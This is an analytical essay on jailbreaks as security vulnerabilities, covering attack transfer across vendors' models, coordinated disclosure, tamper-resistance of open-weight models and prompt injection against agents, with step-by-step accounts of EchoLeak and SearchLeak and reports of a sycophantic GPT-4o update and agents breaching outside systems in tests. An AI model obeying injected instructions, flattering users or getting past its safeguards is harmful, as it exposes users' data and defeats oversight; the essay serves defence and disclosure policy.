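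A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so the argument can no longer rely on infinitely many forbidden ones. The proof allows that the statement about program length may be false, and counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify that statement. This gives no reason to think a safeguard will fail. Vassilev's practical point that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test is more persuasive, and it is a good reason to expect gaps, though not a proof.

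The practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. NIST reports that Vassilev wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

### A bypass can exist and still be hard to find

Even a proof that every model has a jailbreak would not show how hard it would be to find one. Encryption, for example, depends on the right key being hard to find, even though it certainly exists. Anyone could read an encrypted message by trying every possible key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try in practice.

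Vassilev notes that the incompleteness proof does not include a method for constructing an attack prompt. The proof by Wolf and colleagues does, but to use it an attacker needs something that resembles the model's bad source. Even a five-sentence prompt might take a long time to find.

Estimates of attack cost are much less dependable for jailbreaks than for encryption, where cryptographers have spent decades attacking precisely specified ciphers. The costs FAR.AI published for jailbreaks depend on one toolkit. A new technique could suddenly make them obsolete, so developers have to keep repeating such measurements.

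Testing gives better evidence than the theorems do that jailbreaks will persist. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, counted 130 working bypasses on one Anthropic release, 91 on a later one and 11 on the most recent, though testers had had little time with the last model, so its total may be too low. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to shut down those that succeed. It has an obvious interest in persuading people that perfection is an unreasonable standard, but outside testers' results support its view so far. Those results can't show what a different kind of model might achieve, so permanence is a reasonable working assumption about today's designs but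 isn't established for all future AI.

### One class with many instances

If jailbreaks are a class of weakness, the class is the tendency of learned safeguards to fail on some inputs. It should have a single entry in the CWE, which still has no obvious place for a failed refusal. An instance of the class is a technique that works on a particular version of a model, and a developer may be able to block it.

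The first two Spectre variants have their own CVE numbers, and the CWE has an entry for the wider class of weakness (CWE-1420). Each variant is a distinct mechanism, however many programs exploit it. Jailbreak records could likewise describe techniques rather than individual prompts. The use of coded answers to get past Anthropic's output classifier would get its own record because it worked in a distinct way and needed a new defence, but a reworded copy of the same attack would not.

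Developers would also have to budget for jailbreak defence as a running cost, and buyers would have to ask how hard it is to get a dangerous result from a model compared with getting it elsewhere, rather than whether the model can be jailbroken. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, blocking the technique on Fable 5 did little to make that demonstration harder to get.

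### When permanence becomes an excuse

Calling a class of weakness permanent can give developers an excuse to ignore instances they could fix. An old public jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though no theorem made that inevitable. Google's argument that fixes need long-term work could give developers a similar excuse. Such neglect can last a long time. David C recalls that when SQL injection attacks peaked, few websites had dealt with the risk.

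Accepting that a class of weakness is permanent doesn't excuse neglecting it. Resilient Cyber points out that software will always have vulnerabilities, and that the security industry responded by building systems to find, rank and repair them. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), an essay on the class of attacks that includes Spectre, accepts that it may be unfair to judge old designs by later lessons, but considers it fair to judge new designs by whether they apply those lessons. By that standard, a developer can be forgiven for missing a new jailbreak technique, but not for releasing a new model that is vulnerable to a published one.

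A developer may sometimes have good reason to leave a known jailbreak open, for instance if blocking it would stop a lot of harmless work and prevent very little harm. Computer owners face a similar choice with Spectre, and Linux lets them turn off many of the defences to gain speed. But someone who does that on their own machine mostly risks their own data. When a developer leaves a jailbreak open, most of the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision, so the developer owes them an explanation.

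## Who is responsible when one attack works on every vendor's model?

Each developer is responsible for the safeguards on its own models, even if the same jailbreak works on everyone else's. It is much less clear who should tell all the affected developers, find out how badly each model fails, and decide when to publish. In conventional security, a coordinator often does this when many products share a flaw. A coordinator could do some of this for jailbreaks too, but AI developers have no shared component to repair, they forbid different things, and an attack that always works on one model may never work on another.

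### Attacks built on one model and tried on another

The best-known demonstration of transfer is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023). Zou and colleagues used a program to search for short strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make a model comply. The program needed access to a model's parameters, so they ran it on small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, with 25 harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent them to commercial models whose parameters they could not see.

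| Target model | Harmful requests answered without the strings | Harmful requests answered with the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of several strings worked. The best single string succeeded 34.5% of the time on GPT-4. Even in 2023, some models were much more vulnerable than others to the same attack.

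Those models are long out of date, and transfer to newer commercial models is often weaker. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. They transferred well to several open-weight models from other companies, but succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 20.8% of the time. Possible reasons include filters around the commercial model, its size and its different safety training. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an image-based attack had limited success on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests the cause was the large difference in size between these targets and the small model used to create the image.

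Attacks often transfer better between models from the same developer. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), attacks developed on a small Qwen model worked 64% of the time on a much larger Qwen model, compared with 43% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and 45% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-20b worked 71% of the time on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, and attacks developed on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 worked 70% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that releases an open-weight model may therefore be helping attackers develop attacks that work on its commercial models.

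### One prompt on 23 models

A simpler test of transfer is to try one finished prompt unchanged on many models. A safety researcher did this after coming across a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while working on something else. The prompt soon worked on three of the four leading models the researcher tried. A later test covered 23 models from seven providers.

The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher sent each request on its own and then inside the jailbreak prompt. If a model allowed it, the researcher tested it with and without step-by-step reasoning. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and only a score of 1 counted as a success.

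The jailbreak worked nearly every time on all the DeepSeek models, on Llama 4 Maverick and on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. Reasoning made the jailbreak much less effective on some models. On Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it worked for 99.4% of the requests without reasoning and 23.5% with it. For its successor, Kimi K3, the rates were about 20% and zero. With reasoning on, Meta's service blocked all 179 attempts on Muse Spark 1.1.

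A developer whose model fails such a test can't reasonably blame a weakness that all language models share, because other developers' models resisted the same prompt. The test is weaker evidence about resistance to jailbreaks in general, because the researcher had been reporting the prompt to developers since September 2025 and some may have blocked only this attack. Grok models, for example, failed reliably in 2025 but mostly resisted later, and their developer hasn't confirmed whether it fixed this jailbreak or improved its safeguards more broadly.

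The same prompt also seems to exploit different weaknesses in different models. When the researcher removed one component, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fix that works for one developer may therefore not protect another's model.

### Why attacks transfer

One explanation, as with image classifiers, is that developers train their models on much of the same data. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. A data-specific prompt is one that harmful text is likely to follow, given the patterns in the training data, so it tends to work on any model that has learned those patterns. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and generally fails on others.

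The paper classifies most attacks as model-specific, including the kind that Zou and colleagues used. This is hard to reconcile with the high transfer rates of 2023. The discrepancy may arise partly because Zou and colleagues searched for strings that worked on several models at once, which would favour weaknesses the models shared. They also found that running the search for too long could reduce transfer, probably because the strings became too closely fitted to those models.

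Developers also use similar training methods. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that most safety training data consists of single requests and replies. An attack spread over a long conversation can therefore get past many developers' training. The survey tested how well 13 types of attack transferred to three open-weight models, and average success ranged from 4% to 43% depending on the type.

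If poor training is the reason one attack works on many vendors' models, better training should help. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested a training defence against attacks developed for one harmful request and reused on another. The defence cut their success rate from 51.3% to 1.8%. The paper concludes that this kind of transfer results from insufficient safety training and is not a basic property of language models. But its result is only indirect evidence about transfer between vendors, because it tested transfer between requests.

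The most direct evidence concerns how models represent text internally. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 attacks, and measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

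To measure how similar the models were, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they paired every prompt with the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score for two models is the number of pairs that appear for both models divided by the number that appear for at least one. No two models with a high score showed weak transfer, although some with a low score showed strong transfer.

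Angell and colleagues then made three pairs of models more alike by training one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the newly trained model became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. Three pairs is a small sample, but the researchers changed the similarity themselves, so the result is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. The result may also help explain why the 2023 strings worked so well on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

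*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines how successful attacks affect the internal activity of four small models. For each model, the researchers calculated a "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Attack strings that pushed a model's activity strongly away from this direction were more likely to transfer. Strings also transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker training than in the opposite direction.

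These explanations are compatible, since models that learn from similar data by similar methods may well end up with similar internal representations. No single company caused this similarity, so none can be blamed for the fact that attacks transfer between models. But each company still chooses how to train its model and what safeguards to put around it. Angell and colleagues recommend adding external classifiers because they think the underlying flaw is in how models represent text.

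### A claim about every major model

In July 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that worked on all major models, and to be withholding it for disclosure. Without the technique, test results or confirmation from the developers, outsiders can't tell whether it produced one forbidden answer from each model or was a universal jailbreak of them all. Willison noted that in mid-June, before Pliny's claim, Anthropic was still saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Mythos.

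The claim still rests on Pliny's word. Pliny has stayed active and, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a Chinese news report, published what appeared to be the full system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of the model's release in September. It ran to about 275,000 characters, roughly ten times the length of the version Anthropic had published. But extracting a system prompt doesn't show that someone can get past a model's safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, and it isn't evidence about other companies' models.

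If the July claim is true, withholding the technique made sense only if the developers received it. Otherwise, the public would know that every major model had a vulnerability, but the developers would lack the details they needed to fix it.

### How security handles a flaw with many owners

Security specialists have dealt with shared flaws before. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to plant false addresses in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The weakness came from the design of the protocol, so it affected servers from many companies. Kaminsky told the main vendors privately, and they agreed on a common change. On 8 July, several of them, including Microsoft and Cisco, released patches together. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details secret for a month, but they became public after about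 two weeks.

The patches made the servers' queries harder to predict, so an attacker needed far more attempts to succeed, but the weakness remained. The fact that developers can only make jailbreaks more difficult therefore doesn't by itself rule out this kind of coordination.

A flaw in a shared software library is easier to handle. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a serious bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library used in many products. The OpenSSL project could write a single fix, and everyone using the library had to install it.

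In both cases, it helps if everyone publishes at the same time, because once one vendor announces a patch, attackers can study it and look for the same weakness in products that haven't been patched. The CERT Coordination Center used one publication date for its 2025 note on two jailbreaks, although it gave some vendors much less notice than others.

AI developers don't always disclose shared problems together. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. This wasn't a jailbreak, and the early announcements probably gave attackers little they could use. If a jailbreak worked on all four companies'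 models, the first company's announcement could lead attackers to the other three.

### Where the comparison fails

The vendors in the DNS case could make the same change because their products followed the same written protocol. Chat models have no common specification for refusing a request, so a coordinator can't send every developer the same patch. It can send them all the same examples of an attack, but each developer has to retrain its own model or classifier, and what works for one may not work for another.

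Developers can sometimes quickly fix a shared flaw that involves a specific mechanism. Willison describes a case in which researchers told several AI providers about a weakness in how the companies protected their models' hidden reasoning. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working.

The lack of a common fix also makes it hard to count vulnerabilities. If each independently fixable bug gets its own CVE number, a jailbreak that affects seven vendors would need at least seven. CERT/CC's approach of assigning one tracking number per technique suits jailbreaks better, as long as each vendor's entry lists the affected versions and whether the vendor has fixed them.

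Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. In the test of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests without a jailbreak, nearly always on the grounds that the information was already well documented. Gemini, Grok and Kimi models also answered some directly. If a developer permits an answer, a prompt that obtains it doesn't violate that developer's policy. The same report could therefore describe a vulnerability in one company's model and acceptable behaviour in another's. Coordinators could limit this problem by testing whether an attack transfers with requests that all the affected developers prohibit.

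Even when developers agree on the policy, a jailbreak's severity can differ between their models. *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* (2025), a record in 0DIN's catalogue, lists 11 models from seven vendors under a single rating of "Low". A company can't learn from that rating whether its own model fails once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. Another 0DIN record is more useful because it gives test scores for individual models. Severity also depends on a model's abilities, since the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a model that can help with a serious cyberattack than on one that can't.

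The first of these records gives a disclosure date of 13 March 2025, but the affected models include GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which came out later. Developers therefore need to check new models against old reports, including reports about their competitors' models.

### Who should do what

A researcher who finds a jailbreak on one model may not be well placed to check the others. One company's safe harbour doesn't protect someone who tests a competitor's model, so testing seven vendors' models could break several sets of terms. It is reasonable to expect the researcher to warn any developer whose model they know is affected, but not to test the whole industry.

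The developer that receives the report is better placed to pass it on, but the CVE rules don't clearly require it to. The rules' requirement to report faults to other suppliers covers components, and a competitor's model is not a component of the developer's product. The developer may also have a commercial reason to wait, because publication looks better for a company that has already fixed the problem than for one that hasn't.

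An independent coordinator is therefore the best candidate to notify all the developers and set the disclosure date, and some researchers have proposed a clearinghouse to do this. The coordinator should warn developers with weaker safeguards no later than the leading developers, because attacks developed on well-defended models tend to transfer to weaker ones. It would also need permission to test the models and a contact at each developer who can assess a technical report.

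The coordinator shouldn't let the slowest developer postpone publication indefinitely, because other people may find the same technique during the embargo. For example, the researcher who ran the 23-model test found that Pliny had independently developed a similar prompt. A fixed deadline, with a public list of affected models but no working prompt, would let customers respond without giving attackers the technique. A deadline would help less with open-weight models, because their developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

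## What can a vulnerability report achieve for an open-weight model?

A report about an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can't lead to a fix for every copy. It can still help companies that run the model for other people, the developer of the next version, and anyone deciding whether to release a model. It does very little to stop someone from misusing a copy they already have, and that person often doesn't need a jailbreak.

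### What a download changes

In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If someone found a similar problem in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not withdraw the old one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that an update helps only if the people who build on the model adopt it.

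Filters, monitoring and bans work only when the developer runs the model. A downloaded copy has only the safeguards trained into the model, and further training can remove them.

Casper and colleagues estimate that this kind of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for models that resist it longer than most. Larger models cost more to tamper with. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models. The public radio station WYSU reported in May 2026 that the work used to require time and deep expertise but had become much easier in recent months.

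Once one skilled team has removed an open-weight model's safeguards, everyone else can download the result, although running the largest models still takes expensive hardware. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Tech Policy Press describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told one such model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered without a jailbreak, but the article doesn't establish that the answer would have worked.

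The CVE Program judges physical attacks by whether the product is supposed to withstand them, and the same test suits cases where people remove safeguards from their own copy of a model. By that test, the ability to remove ordinary refusal training is not a vulnerability, because developers have no good grounds for claiming that such training can withstand removal. A way to defeat a safeguard that the developer had advertised as tamper-resistant would be a vulnerability.

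### Training meant to survive tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to make a model's refusals harder to remove. Many simulate an attacker's modifications during training and teach the model to keep refusing despite them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work.

One study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences. For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were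 compliant, specific and convincing.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but two larger ones did no better in a preliminary test, scoring up to 0.88 and 0.93. Training on harmless material also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model to its own business can weaken the safeguards by accident.

The most effective published defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. It also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one, though part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

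Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. On two models, four defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general scores from around 40% to below 10% and still didn't make them safe. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used little training and mostly harmless data. One defence, tuned for that attack, reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might protect against careless modification, but a determined attacker can train the model for longer.

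Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best ones last several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Published defences for hosted models failed similarly once testers adapted their attacks to them.

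### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, so a little more training can bring it back. A developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

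The researchers trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, they searched the collection for terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, they used a classifier to check the documents flagged in the final stage and kept nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

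O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of harmless biology that overlaps with weapons work, to avoid testing for actual weapons instructions. The filtered models did poorly on it but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and did so for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods.

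Filtering also makes jailbreaks less useful, because a filtered model lacks knowledge of the subject even when an attacker gets it to comply. The attacker would need suitable training material to add that knowledge, and Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it through documents or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

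The models were also small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test, so the result may not hold for a leading model. Casper and colleagues note that larger models might need more extensive filtering, and that a different version of the method was ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole area of science, and has worked less well for niche topics and for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper are the first two authors on both papers, so the later one is not an independent assessment, though it reports these unfavourable results.

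In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still considered filtering one of the most durable defences. They also mention attempts to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model, so that the developer could withhold those parts at release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

Knowledge of cyberattacks is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Some developers want their models to have that knowledge. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

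### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are now capable enough for missing safeguards to matter. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, though still well behind the strongest closed American models.

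Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published for Anthropic, reports tests in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser bug in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, built 56.

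Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Z.ai and its chief executive favours more caution about open models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises a reply from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it isn't strong evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

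The subject had also reached the general news by October. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that, according to researchers, China's embrace of open-weight models was narrowing its AI gap with the United States.

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems can protect Z.ai's own service, but someone with a downloaded copy can run the model without them.

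Several companies that release open-weight models, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, keep jailbreak reports out of their ordinary vulnerability process. The framework that Z.ai wrote with the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI (Tse et al.) recommends feedback channels and continued monitoring after release. It doesn't explain how or how quickly a developer should respond to a report of a failed safeguard.

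### When nobody can install the fix for everyone

Security researchers also find vulnerabilities in products that will never receive another update. Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the internet can take over a home router whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The bug can still get a CVE number, and a public warning helps because owners can replace the router and internet providers can block the attack.

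An open-weight model fits part of that system better than a hosted model does. A downloaded model is a fixed file, so a record can identify exactly which version has the problem, whereas a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

The comparison with the router works well for a company that uses an open-weight model in its own product. If a pharmacy runs a customer chatbot on such a model, a report can prompt it to add a filter, install a newer version or stop the chatbot from reading customer records. The pharmacy, like the router's owner, wants to prevent the attack, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it will ignore both the report and any update.

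Working out which companies to warn can be difficult because people modify open-weight models, rename them and share the results. One weakness may be present in many products whose owners don't know which model they depend on. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from a model's parameters which earlier model it came from. A coordinator could use these to trace affected versions on sharing sites, but would still have no way to find private copies. Each company would also have to test its own version, since even changes made for harmless purposes can weaken the safeguards.

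A report can also improve the developer's next release. Better refusals will mainly benefit companies that leave them in place, because an attacker can remove them from the new model too. Filtering the training data is more likely to hinder attackers. They can still use the old model, but they have less reason to as newer models become more capable.

Reports are most valuable before the developer releases the weights, when it can still withhold them. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release in which selected outsiders test a model while the developer keeps control of it. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in this way and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this as good practice, though Z.ai is describing its own release. Anthropic's results show that the process didn't produce safeguards that could withstand simple attacks.

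A report at this stage should cover what the model can do without its refusals, and how much that adds to tools people already have. Showing that a jailbreak works is not enough, because the developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss by training copies for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release.

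A government review can test an open model with its safeguards removed. If the model is too dangerous in that state, the reviewer can say so before the weights are released. This answers the objection, discussed in Tech Policy Press, that governments needn't review open models because anyone can strip out the safeguards.

### Whether to publish the weakness

Publishing a vulnerability usually helps defenders because a patch comes with it or soon after. When many copies of a model will never be patched, critics can argue that publishing a jailbreak gives attackers a permanent advantage. Some of those attackers would not have found the jailbreak themselves. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools rather than modify a model. The same technique may also work on hosted models.

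The opposing argument is that secrecy protects nobody when anyone can alter the model. Keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't hinder a serious attacker, who can retrain a copy or download one without refusals. But it does prevent honest users from learning about weaknesses in the safeguards they depend on. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that some experts see safety advantages in open models and compare them to open-source software. Outsiders can study both closely, but they can't warn anyone about the flaws they find if they have to keep their findings secret.

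The argument against secrecy is stronger when the attacker controls a copy of the model and versions without safeguards already exist than when the attacker is a customer of the pharmacy. The customer can't retrain the chatbot's model and may well need the jailbreak, and the pharmacy needs time to respond. A researcher should therefore warn the main companies that host the model as well as its developer, and publish only after a fixed delay.

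Researchers should publish faster when a tamper-resistant safeguard fails, because a developer that wrongly trusts it may release a dangerous model that can't be taken back. Developers considering the same defence need to know promptly that it failed and how much effort it took to break, even if the researcher shares the exact method only with people trying to repair the defence.

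## When does jailbreaking an AI agent become an ordinary security breach?

A jailbreak becomes an ordinary security breach when it lets someone use permissions they don't have. This rarely happens with a plain chatbot, which can only return text. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, files, browsers or code execution, and those tools come with permissions. Anyone who controls the agent can use those permissions to read files, send mail or run programs. The victim then loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, so even the narrow reading of a security policy covers the attack.

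### Borrowed authority

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that a system's owner did not grant. One way to do this is to exploit a confused deputy, which David C compares language models to. For example, suppose a print service can read every file on a shared computer, and a user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, it will print the file for the user. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the user's permissions instead.

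An agent can be a confused deputy too. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions by searching an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which went as follows:

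1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. The outsider is allowed to send the employee mail, but has no access to the company's documents.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searches with the employee's permissions and retrieves the outsider's email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and places sensitive information in a web address in its answer. It is now using the employee's authority to serve the outsider.
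4. The employee's browser automatically requests that address, which delivers the information to the outsider's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

Copilot's access to the documents and the employee's questions about them were both authorized. The breach occurred because text from someone with almost no permissions controlled how Copilot used the employee's permissions. Ravia compares this to a weakness in Unix systems, where an ordinary user can sometimes misuse a program that runs with its owner's higher privileges.

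### Whose agent, and whose permissions

These four hypothetical cases show how the same technique can be harmless or serious, depending on who uses it and what the agent can reach.

| Who gives the instructions | What the agent does | Whose permissions it uses | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user, to an agent on their own computer | Deletes the user's own files | The user's | None |
| A customer, to a shop's support agent | Shows another customer's order | The shop's | Between two customers |
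| An outsider, through an email | Sends out a company's documents | An employee's | Between the outsider and the company |
| A user, to an agent on their own computer | Breaks into another company's network | The user's, plus any it gains by hacking | Between the user and the other company |

A user who gets an agent to delete their own files may have broken the developer's rules, but could have deleted the files without it. A training exercise from Microsoft (2026) shows how much it matters where the agent runs. People download a deliberately vulnerable agent and try to make it open the calculator program. If they succeed, the calculator opens on their own computer. If a company hosted the same agent for customers, the attack would run a program on the company's server.

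The shop's customer has carried out both a jailbreak and a privilege escalation, because the customer is the agent's own user but has less access than the agent. An employee could do the same at work if the agent there used a shared account with access to all the company's files. If the agent had only the employee's own access, the employee would gain no new access to the company's systems.

In the email case the agent's user is the victim. This is prompt injection, and the user can't prevent it by behaving well.

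The attack on another company is harder to classify. The jailbreak doesn't give the user any permissions on the target's network. The agent has to exploit weaknesses there to get in, and the CVE system would record those weaknesses, not the jailbreak. For the agent's developer this is misuse, like using a chatbot to help write malware, although an agent that carries out the whole attack could do much more damage.

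### Two leaks from Copilot

Microsoft had several defences against attacks like EchoLeak. A classifier screened for injected instructions but missed the email because it read like a message to the employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not catch some ways of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to an outside server.

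Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft described the problem as "AI command injection" that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The company assigned it the number CVE-2025-32711, even though customers had nothing to install, and reported no known attacks on them. Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

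Microsoft's published changes were to the software around the model. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. They relied on public information and did not reproduce the attack, so Microsoft may also have made changes it didn't publicise.

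OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made the research agent search a user's inbox and send out what it found. Its discoverers reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the theft on its own network. EchoLeak got a CVE number, but under OpenAI's current policy, a flaw on OpenAI's own servers generally wouldn't.

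A year after EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the attack needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link and could expose anything the victim was able to find through Copilot's search, including emails and private files. It combined three weaknesses:

- Copilot's search page treated text in a link as instructions from the user.
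- The software that made Copilot's answers safe to display did so too late, after the browser had already begun to act on them.
- The browser trusted Microsoft's Bing search engine, which could be made to contact an outside server.

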